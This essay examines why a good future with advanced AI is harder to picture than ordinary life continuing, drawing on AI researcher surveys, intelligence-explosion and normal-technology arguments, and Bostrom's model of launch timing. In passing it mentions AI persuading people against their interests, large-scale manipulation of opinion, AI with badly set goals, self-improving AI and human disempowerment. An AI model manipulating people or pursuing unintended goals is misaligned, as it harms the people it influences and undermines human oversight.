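# Why a good outcome of advanced AI is hard to describe, compared with life continuing as it is

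## What does the argument claim?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it, and some also aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the most capable people in every field. Transformative AI is a broader term for any AI that affects society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it can't do everything a person can. Researchers have written a great deal about how these technologies could end in disaster, but much less about what life would be like if they didn't. The philosopher William MacAskill has remarked that almost no one has set out a positive vision of that future.

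This gap matters most when people compare a future with advanced AI to one without it. People can easily picture the future without it (the status-quo baseline), in which ordinary life goes on and gradually improves, with, say, better medicine and less poverty. Most people can describe a good future with advanced AI only by listing the catastrophes it would have to avoid, and it is hard to look forward to a future described that way when the alternative is familiar and tolerable.

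### A forum question from 2024

The 2024 online forum question *Pondering how good or bad things will be in the AGI future* describes the difficulty in everyday language. The poster had heard someone on a podcast say he hoped AGI would arrive in his lifetime, and found that hope confusing.

The post begins with a thought experiment in which language models never appeared and AGI was impossible, because history or the laws of nature had been different. Technology and politics could still get better, and the world might eventually meet the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets on matters such as poverty, health and education. People would still die, though perhaps much later than they do now. They would still be sad at times, and humanity would still run some risk of extinction, though perhaps a smaller one. The author judges whether this is good enough by a modest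 test, which is whether living in the 2010s was better than not living at all. The author thinks it was much better, "at least for the average population in my area", and that a 2010s without AGI could still have developed into something better.

The post then turns to the actual future, in which AI progress will very likely continue. The author cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers for a 5% or greater chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something like it, and adds that a protracted and very unpleasant catastrophe seems at least as likely as a quick one. The author then asks whether the remaining 95% of possible futures go well. After much reading about what could go wrong, the author has not found one concrete scenario that seems both likely and promising. Descriptions of a world without suffering seem to the author like fantasy, which can ignore real constraints such as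 how people find meaning, how they treat one another and how they feel as they spend their days. The post ends by asking readers for a promising picture of the remaining 95%, and for what they expect a typical day in 2050 to be like.

This is one person's report of a failed search, so it is weak evidence about what exists, but it is useful because its steps are so plain. One step needs correcting, because the 95% includes not only worlds with a benevolent AGI but also worlds where AGI never arrives, where it changes less than people expected, and where it makes life worse without ending it. Part of the 95% is therefore ordinary life, which the author likes, but part of it is bad, which makes it harder to find something promising.

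### Three claims that can come apart

The post runs together three claims, and a reader could accept any one of them and reject the others.

One of the argument's claims is that ordinary life does not simply continue. The author finds a world liveable if AGI is impossible there, but nobody can choose that world. People can at most choose to delay AI, restrict it or stop building it, and an individual can't do even this much ("nobody is asking you for your permission anyway", as the author says). Whether ordinary life would survive alongside advanced AI is a factual question. If it would, and people could take AI or leave it, the lack of an attractive description would be a curiosity rather than the serious complaint it becomes if the change is coming to everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also disputes whether ordinary life is a fair standard of comparison, because everyone now alive will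 die even without advanced AI.

Another claim is that "no catastrophe" is too broad to describe a particular future. The catastrophe in question is usually an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent loss of nearly all the value the future could have had. Ruling that out leaves every other future possible, from the wonderful to the barely tolerable. This claim is close to a point of logic, and I doubt many readers will deny it. They may disagree about how much it matters, since someone who thinks catastrophe is likely may reasonably not care yet which of the other futures we get.

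The boldest claim is that no available account of an AI future is both attractive and plausible. A single account that is both would refute it. The two requirements conflict because a writer can make a future more attractive by assuming away its difficulties (who owns the machines, what people do all day, who can overrule whom), but each such assumption makes the future less likely. The claim covers only available accounts, so even if every account in 2024 was poor, someone could still have written a better one in 2025.

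Describing a good outcome is different from judging it to be good or reaching it. Describing a future means saying what is in it, in enough detail that people could tell whether they were living in it. Judging it means deciding whether it is good, and for whom. Reaching it means finding a path to it from the present.

People can fail to describe a future and still be able to reach it or judge whether it would be good. A patient can be certain that recovery would be good without having a treatment or any picture of the ten years after it. A novelist can describe a society in detail and leave readers divided over whether they would want to live in it. Nobody in 1750 could have described life in a rich country today, yet people got here, and most of them would not go back. The forum author's failure to find a convincing description does mean that people who are asked to welcome AGI have to do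 so without knowing what it will lead to. It doesn't show that the future will be bad or that nobody can reach a good one.

Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, mostly concerns how to reach a good outcome rather than how to describe one. Someone would still have to decide what a perfectly aligned system should pursue. Its developers could solve the technical problem completely and still be no better than anyone else at describing a typical day in 2050.

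### What AI researchers expect

The 5% in the forum post comes from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Since 2016 it has surveyed researchers who publish in the leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the page for the current round, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

In one question in the series, respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide their probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. AI Impacts defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a higher bar than AGI because it includes cost and leaves no task out. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of the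 best outcome, "extremely good", and human extinction as an example of the worst, "extremely bad". The three outcomes between them are "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

Researchers have leaned towards good outcomes since they were first surveyed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey that used the same outcomes. The average respondent put 18% on neutral, 16% on "on balance bad" and 7% on "extremely bad", which leaves about 59% for the two good outcomes combined. The medians for those three outcomes were 16%, 10% and 2%, compared with 20%, 10% and 5% in the 2016 survey. About 11% of the 2019 respondents put all of their probability on the good outcomes.

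*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes the 2023 round, which drew the most respondents. Of these, 68.3% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The median probability given to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Views overlapped, with 64% of respondents putting some probability on both extremes. Among net optimists, 48.4% gave at least 5% to extremely bad outcomes, and 58.6% of net pessimists gave at least 5% to extremely good ones.

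A second question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without assuming that high-level machine intelligence will exist. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put this question to 241 language models and compared their answers with those 1,321 researchers gave in 2023. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

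AI Impacts collected answers for its current survey round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them, after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median probability respondents gave for extinction or disempowerment was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a lower quartile of 1% and takes the spread to mean that the field agrees on nothing.

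With these newer figures, the forum author would be asking about the other 90%. But the doubling of the median probably overstates the change. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two points.

There are reasons to treat all of these numbers with caution. Only about one in ten of the people invited replied, and Portfolio relays the survey team's warning that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey drew from. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk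 perspective". According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent who completed the survey was asked about the subject in two different forms, and four versions of the question produced similar answers in 2023, with medians of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is a decent reply to the worry that one unlucky phrase produced the result, but it answers Dietterich less well because all four versions mentioned extinction.

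In the current round of the survey, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. They gave 2098 as the year in which machines could take over every occupation. The 56-year gap is hard to explain, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects like this one among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. The gap also suggests that many respondents had no settled picture of the future they were predicting.

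The five outcomes would not have given researchers a picture of a good future if they didn't already have one. Anyone could check whether "human extinction" had happened, but "rapid growth in human flourishing" describes only a direction of change and leaves open what flourishing consists of, who gets it and where the growth ends up. "On balance good" comes with no example. One researcher might choose it while imagining today's world with cheap energy and fewer cancers. Another might imagine a society in which nobody works and a few companies own everything but pay out generously, and a third might imagine a civilisation of digital minds with a small, contented human population. All three answers would count towards the same percentage, though each researcher might be appalled by what the others had pictured.

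Bad outcomes are described in far more detail. AI Impacts also asked researchers how concerning various developments would be over the next thirty years, and Portfolio lists the answers. AI that makes false information easier to spread was a substantial or extreme concern for 83% of researchers, large-scale manipulation of public opinion for 77%, and several other developments for roughly 70% each, including engineered viruses in the hands of dangerous groups, authoritarian control of populations and growing inequality. Fewer researchers, 46%, were as concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals. Most of these developments could happen without anything close to extinction, so they fall within the 90% or 95% that the forum author hoped someone would make look good.

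## Would ordinary life continue alongside advanced AI?

People who have electricity, antibiotics and the internet still go to work and raise children, so it is natural to guess that they will keep doing so with AI. Whether that guess is right depends largely on how quickly the changes come, because people have usually had decades to get used to a new technology.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the main argument that society won't have decades to adapt this time. They expect AI systems to become able to do the work of human researchers. Because developers can copy and improve AI systems much faster than universities can train scientists, the world's total research effort would then grow enormously. Technologies that would otherwise have taken a century would arrive within about ten years, while governments, courts and voters went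 on working at their usual pace.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. Astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only twenty-four hours, they would probably have chosen a far riskier course.

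If everything sped up equally, history would run faster and end in the same place, but people don't speed up. In a second version of MacAskill and Moorhouse's thought experiment, the century lasts as long as usual but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions have fixed schedules too. The US drug regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects companies to hand work over to AI quickly, and governments to do so slowly because of worries about data privacy and procurement. The people who write the rules would therefore fall furthest behind. He and Moorhouse claim that people would have too little time to decide things well, not that fast progress is worse than slow progress.

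The quantitative part of the argument uses a standard economic model of how research produces technology:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = \alpha S^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

Here $A$ is the level of technology, $S$ is research effort, $\alpha$ is a constant, and the left-hand side is the growth rate of technology. The exponent $\lambda$ is below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent $\beta$ reflects ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse follow earlier economists in setting $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 2.4. If research effort grows at 4% a year, roughly as it did over the last century, technology improves by 1.25% a year ($0.75 \times 4\% / 2.4$).

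Sustaining ten times that rate for a decade would require research effort to jump about 21.5-fold ($10^{1/0.75}$) at the start and then grow by 40% a year. By the end of the decade it would be about 600 times its starting level, roughly what it would reach by doubling every year.

AI research effort might grow much faster than a human workforce, which can't double every year. In early 2025, the cost of running a model of given ability was falling about tenfold a year and the hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold, so the amount of AI work possible was growing about 25-fold a year. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI matches human research effort only after training runs have stopped getting bigger, and other improvements slow down too, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year. That is a ten-million-fold increase over a decade, which they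 estimate would produce more than 300 years of progress.

The conservative scenario doesn't require AI to improve itself in a runaway loop. Such a loop would speed everything up, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of one at roughly even. It would keep going only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the performance of AI software. Most inventions fall far short of this. The first office photocopier presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next one, but so little that the effect died out at once.

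The argument still depends on three assumptions. AI has to match human researchers across nearly all their mental work, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades. Hardware and software have to keep improving for some years after that. And thinking has to be able to replace much of the rest of research, such as experiments, laboratory equipment and waiting for results.

The assumption about thinking looks the weakest. At some point, extra researchers may have little left to do until an experiment finishes. MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with a version of the model in which progress depends on the logarithm of research effort, so each tenfold increase in effort adds only a fixed amount. A ten-million-fold increase then raises technological growth to 19.6% a year. That is still somewhat more than ten times a baseline of 1.5%, but it ignores the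 growing difficulty of finding ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with this model "the case no longer seems clear".

They reply that AI would design far better experiments, get more out of existing data and eventually run laboratories with robots. They add that overall progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of it even if medicine did not advance. This last point supports the claim about technology more than the claim about ordinary life. If a decade brought a century's worth of new mathematics but no new drugs, most people other than mathematicians might hardly notice.

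Experts are divided on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that researchers considered a similar argument, in which AI does nearly all research and development and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. They typically gave it a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, as respondents had since 2016. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, don't share many of his views.

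### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the opposing case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI may improve quickly, but argue that a better model changes nothing by itself, because somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use the product, and organisations have to reorganise around it. Narayanan's slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

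| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Innovation, or building products | AI code editors | Tests of whether the product helps its users | Products that can do a task but not reliably |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning to use the tools, and safety |
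| Adaptation by society | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

The obstacles are easiest to see where mistakes do serious harm. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting what doctors already knew. The game-playing program AlphaZero could teach itself chess in hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve by practising and collecting data, but developers needed more than twenty years because they couldn't let the cars learn by crashing.

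Narayanan and Kapoor find that AI adoption is slow even where mistakes do little harm. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They compare AI to electricity. Nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had done little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, and they also had to change how they managed and hired people.

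Jobs can also outlast the tasks that seem to define them. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters now expect radiology to grow for decades, though apparently no one has found a skill at which radiologists beat AI. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

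Narayanan sums up the future of work as "Everything will change yet mostly stay the same." He and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their working lives specifying what AI should do and checking that it does it, a shift they compare to the near-total redefinition of work in the industrial revolution. They expect people and organisations to stay in control and to have decades to adjust. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they report telling critics that the world of 2027 would look pretty much like the world of 2025. When the critics asked about 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give a scenario because they don't think anyone can usefully describe a world that far ahead.

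Narayanan and Kapoor describe something closer to industrialisation than to the continuity the forum author had in mind, since the 2010s with better medicine and less poverty would still be recognisably the 2010s. A forum post, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, reads Narayanan as expecting a gradual path to something very like AGI within a few decades, and objects that "normal" is the wrong word for that. The objection is fair if "normal" means familiar, but Narayanan and Kapoor mean that society should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. A change that takes forty years is also much easier to live through than the same change in ten.

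They apply the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. They argue that an AI system can redesign its own software, but that this won't shorten a drug trial, rewrite a law or persuade a hospital to change how it works. They add in a footnote that their whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improving AI arrives.

### Could AI cure cancer and leave the rest alone?

Many people hope for a future between these two, in which AI cures cancer, makes energy cheap and otherwise leaves life as it was. Neither view gives this hope much support. Curing cancer means testing drugs on people, and MacAskill, Moorhouse, Narayanan and Kapoor all name drug testing among the things that will be hardest for AI to speed up. MacAskill can imagine AI inventing thousands of amazing drugs that then have to wait for human trials and regulators. Meanwhile, the same systems could be writing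 software, designing weapons, trading shares and improving AI. AI could cure cancer and leave the rest of life alone only if one of its slower applications succeeded while the faster ones somehow didn't happen.

The limited future would be most stable if medicine needed only narrow tools, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* credits AlphaFold with more than 200 million predicted structures, and the system can't be used to run propaganda campaigns. If a few dozen systems like it could cure most diseases, society could adopt them and do without AGI. But AlphaFold doesn't explain why a protein folds as it does, and biologists still need experiments for much of what matters in designing a drug. An AI that did all of this work would have to read the literature, form hypotheses, plan experiments and learn from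 failures. These general research skills work just as well on pathogens or computer chips.

If curing cancer does take general systems, the limited future lasts only while every owner of such a system uses it for approved purposes and nobody else can build one. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves give reasons to doubt that these conditions would hold. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, they argue that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced systems within months. They also admit that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a hospital or wait for a regulator. They conclude that governments should spread defences throughout society instead of trying to keep AI away from dangerous people, which may well be good policy but assumes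 that the technology will spread.

Competition would make it hard to limit the use of AI, even if everyone meant well. A company that used AI only for medical research would have to survive against rivals that used it for everything, and an army would face the same problem with higher stakes. They could hold back only if doing so put them at little disadvantage, or if they had an agreement they could enforce.

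The limited future could still avoid disaster. Regulation could hold back many uses for years, and good defences might keep misuse tolerable. But people would have to keep working to preserve that future, so it is a poor example of AI leaving the rest of life unchanged.

### Capability, adoption and jobs so far

AI's abilities have grown at least as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. MacAskill and Moorhouse cited an early METR estimate that this horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. It puts the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. METR later corrected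 its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Other groups have since estimated a doubling time of about four months.

METR can no longer track the trend reliably, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. In May 2026 it reported only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A model that succeeds half the time is also far less reliable than a hospital would need, and test tasks are much tidier than most jobs. Long time horizons support the first step of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument, but they aren't evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expected abilities to advance faster than their effects.

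One recent result counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity isn't quite acting against one's own interests, so the prediction hasn't strictly failed, but it now looks much less likely to hold. Persuasion also matters for the argument about delay, because a persuasive AI might talk people into adopting AI.

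The figures on adoption are much more favorable to Narayanan and Kapoor. Data in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) show that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. At that pace, it would take about ten more years to reach 80%. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, and the measure counts a firm that drafts a few emails with AI the same as a firm that has reorganized around AI. Even so, these figures offer little evidence of a compressed century.

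*Lizka's Shortform*, an online post, lists five reasons why automation may be slow: the AI can't do the task, people don't trust it, they prefer a human, they haven't got round to adopting it, or they are protecting human workers. Better AI would remove the first reason and probably weaken the second. It would do little about a preference for humans, and it might strengthen the wish to protect jobs. If most firms that haven't adopted AI are waiting for AI that works, adoption could jump when it arrives, with little warning in the Census figures.

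The evidence on jobs is mixed. Kapoor and Narayanan are reassured by an essay in which the journalist Derek Thompson found average economic growth, US unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (2026), find that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. As the title suggests, this is far from mass unemployment. It also doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who always allowed for heavy losses in a few occupations. However, the gap has appeared within four years of ChatGPT's release, much less time than factory owners took to make good use of electricity. If it spread to older workers, ordinary life would soon feel different to people who rely on a job for income and purpose.

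### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The two views are most likely to disagree about whether AI research will speed itself up, and AI companies have begun to publish figures on this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts Claude's share of the company's merged code at over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

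These numbers suggest that companies have started handing research over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that the field was nowhere close to self-improving AI, which now sounds too confident. But the companies are reporting on their own products, and Anthropic used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude leads. A company can also have AI write most of its code without making discoveries any faster, if the hard part is choosing what to try or waiting for experiments. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

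Outside evidence is limited and less favorable. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both of the results they reviewed. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they are consistent with the idea that AI is better at carrying out research than at judging what is worth finding. METR's doubling times are also inconclusive. They are shorter than they were before 2024, which could be because AI is speeding up its own development or because budgets have grown, and later estimates have not shown a further drop.

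So far, AI's abilities have advanced as MacAskill and Moorhouse described, while its effects on most people's lives have been as Narayanan and Kapoor described. Both could be right for a while, because in 2026 people still run almost every organisation that would have to change. The delays Narayanan and Kapoor describe arise largely because existing organisations have to learn new habits. A company that starts with AI doing most of the work has fewer habits to unlearn, and MacAskill expects such companies to appear quite quickly.

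If AI-run companies and automated laboratories remain rare, or if regulators and customers hold them to the same pace as everyone else, people alive today will probably keep most of what they think of as ordinary life, though their grandchildren may not. But if those companies can research, build and sell without waiting for older organisations to catch up, the slow adoption measured so far is a poor guide to the years ahead, and ordinary life could change within a decade, even for people who choose not to use AI.

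## Is a world without advanced AI the right comparison?

Even if ordinary life could continue, people who prefer it to a future with advanced AI would have to say which ordinary life they mean. They often mix up three versions. One is a world that stays as it is, with today's medicine, wealth and dangers. Another is continued progress without advanced AI, which the forum author imagined as a gradually better version of the 2010s. The third is a world where advanced AI arrives later, after people have had more time to make it safe. Someone who says "don't build it now" could be defending any of the three, and building it now can seem an excellent gamble compared with the present but a foolish one compared with a delay.

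A world that stays as it is today is the easiest to picture, but people who picture it may forget that they would keep ageing. If medicine never improved, nearly everyone now alive would be dead within a century, most of them much sooner.

### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) starts from the fact that about 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. Bostrom thinks building superintelligence is more like bypass surgery than Russian roulette, the comparison other writers have made. Without an operation, a patient with advanced heart disease might expect to live several more months. The chance of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient gets many more years in better health. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book on superintelligence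 *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally maintain that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

He takes a person-affecting view, which means judging an outcome by what it does to particular people, here those alive today. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, since life expectancy worldwide is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, he supposes, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

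$$(1-x)\cdot 1400 > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97\%.$$

The general condition also allows for life getting better or worse:

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\, m_1}{q_1\, m_0}$$

Here $m_0$ is the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40) and $m_1$ is the risk after a successful launch (1/1400). $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the quality of life before and after, and Bostrom assumes both are positive.

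Most of the 97% comes from the 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a case in which medicine doesn't defeat ageing and people gain only 20 years, leaving them 60 instead of 40. The limit then falls to one third, or to two thirds if life also becomes twice as good. One third is far below 97%, but still well above the 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment that the median AI researcher gave in the latest survey.

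The limit also falls if people care less about years that are further away. Bostrom uses 3% a year as a medium discount rate. At that rate, 1,400 years are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted ones and the ordinary 40 are worth about 18, which puts the limit at roughly 44%. People are also averse to risk, and Bostrom points out that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. He finds that a typical degree of risk aversion lengthens the best delay without changing the overall pattern.

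### Never, or later?

In the model so far, ordinary medicine doesn't improve. If it improved without advanced AI, people would have more to lose by gambling on superintelligence. With 100 years left instead of 40, the limit on acceptable risk would be 93%, and with 400 years it would be 71%. If ordinary medicine could give everyone 1,400 years, the only reason to accept any risk from superintelligence would be that it made those years better.

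In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI and lose no more lives than they would in ten years at today's death rates. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. He doesn't estimate how likely it is, although his case for hurrying depends heavily on that likelihood.

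Waiting for AI changes the verdict more than better medicine does. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls by a constant fraction $g$ each year, so after $t$ years it is $p_0e^{-rt}$, where $r=-\ln(1-g)$. Meanwhile people go on dying at the ordinary rate. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes after

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

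years, or at once if this is zero or less. For a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In the table, the best wait is short when safety improves either very slowly or very fast. This is because a long wait during slow progress means more people die for little added safety, while fast progress means most of the safety work is soon done.

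The row for 5% shows why the choice of baseline matters. Launching immediately gives a life expectancy of 700 years, far more than the 40 years expected if nobody ever launches. But waiting almost nine years gives 774, even though about a fifth of the people alive today would die in the meantime. Someone who cites the 97% as a reason to launch today leaves out the option of waiting, which most advocates of caution would choose.

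Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI is built. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterward, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with their work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. In many of his scenarios, developers should therefore be "swift to harbor, slow to berth": they should reach AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

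Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause might go wrong, including AI work moving to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programmes, and governments building oppressive systems to enforce a ban. A short pause could also become permanent. The people in charge would usually be neither very old nor very ill, so they would have good personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Their successors would then have their own reasons to wait, and most people alive today would never see advanced AI.

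### The number nobody can fill in

The model needs a value for $q_1$, the quality of life after AI, which depends on the missing description of a good future. By making $q_1$ positive, Bostrom assumes that every survivor's life is worth living. Given that assumption, the details hardly matter. Doubling the quality of life raises the limit only from 97% to just under 99%. Cutting it to a tenth of today's level still leaves a limit of 71%, because people would live so many more years. A risk-free launch would be worthwhile unless life became less than one thirty-fifth as good as it is now.

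Things look different if life after AI could be bad. The following example is not Bostrom's. Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a 10% chance that everyone dies at once, a 50% chance of 1,400 years at today's quality, and a 40% chance of 1,400 years at some other quality $q$. Today's quality counts as 1, and 0 marks a life no better or worse than not being alive. Launching beats 40 ordinary years if

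$$0.5\cdot 1400 + 0.4\cdot 1400\cdot q > 40, \quad\text{so}\quad q > -\frac{660}{560} \approx -1.18.$$

Launching is the worse choice once $q$ falls below about −1.18, which means that the bad lives are somewhat worse than today's lives are good. At $q=-1$ the sum still favors launching, despite a 40% chance of fourteen centuries of misery for everyone. Many people would refuse that gamble. The threshold also depends heavily on the probabilities, and would rise to −0.45 if the good outcome had a 30% chance and the bad one 60%.

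A person who could end a bad life would not have to endure 1,400 years of it, so very negative values of $q$ are plausible mainly in worlds where people can't leave, or where someone else has the power to keep them alive and suffering. To choose a value for $q$, a reader would have to know who holds power after AI and whether other people can refuse what they are offered. A description of the future would include this information, but the model has only a single number in its place.

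The average of 1,400 years could also hide large inequalities. Suppose only a tenth of people received the new medicine and the rest kept their 40 years. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the limit on acceptable risk would still be 77%, even though nine people in ten would have risked their lives and gained nothing. Bostrom does discuss how people's interests differ. He argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch because they have less to lose and less time to wait, but this holds only if the benefits reach them.

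A person considering heart surgery can ask the surgeon how previous patients have fared, or talk to someone who had the operation ten years ago. Nobody has yet lived in a world with superintelligence, so even a person who accepts the surgery analogy has to guess what life in that world would be like.

### Who is the patient?

The paper dismayed the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he agrees that an aligned superintelligence would probably extend lives radically, but he objects to counting only the people alive today, because he also cares about future generations.

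Haggstrom also thinks that most people want things other than a long and pleasant life. He expects that they would find it crazy to be asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, and that they wouldn't name even 1%. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone launched superintelligence, and he notes that the paper doesn't mention consent. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a patient can decline an operation, but a company could launch superintelligence without the consent of the eight billion people it would affect.

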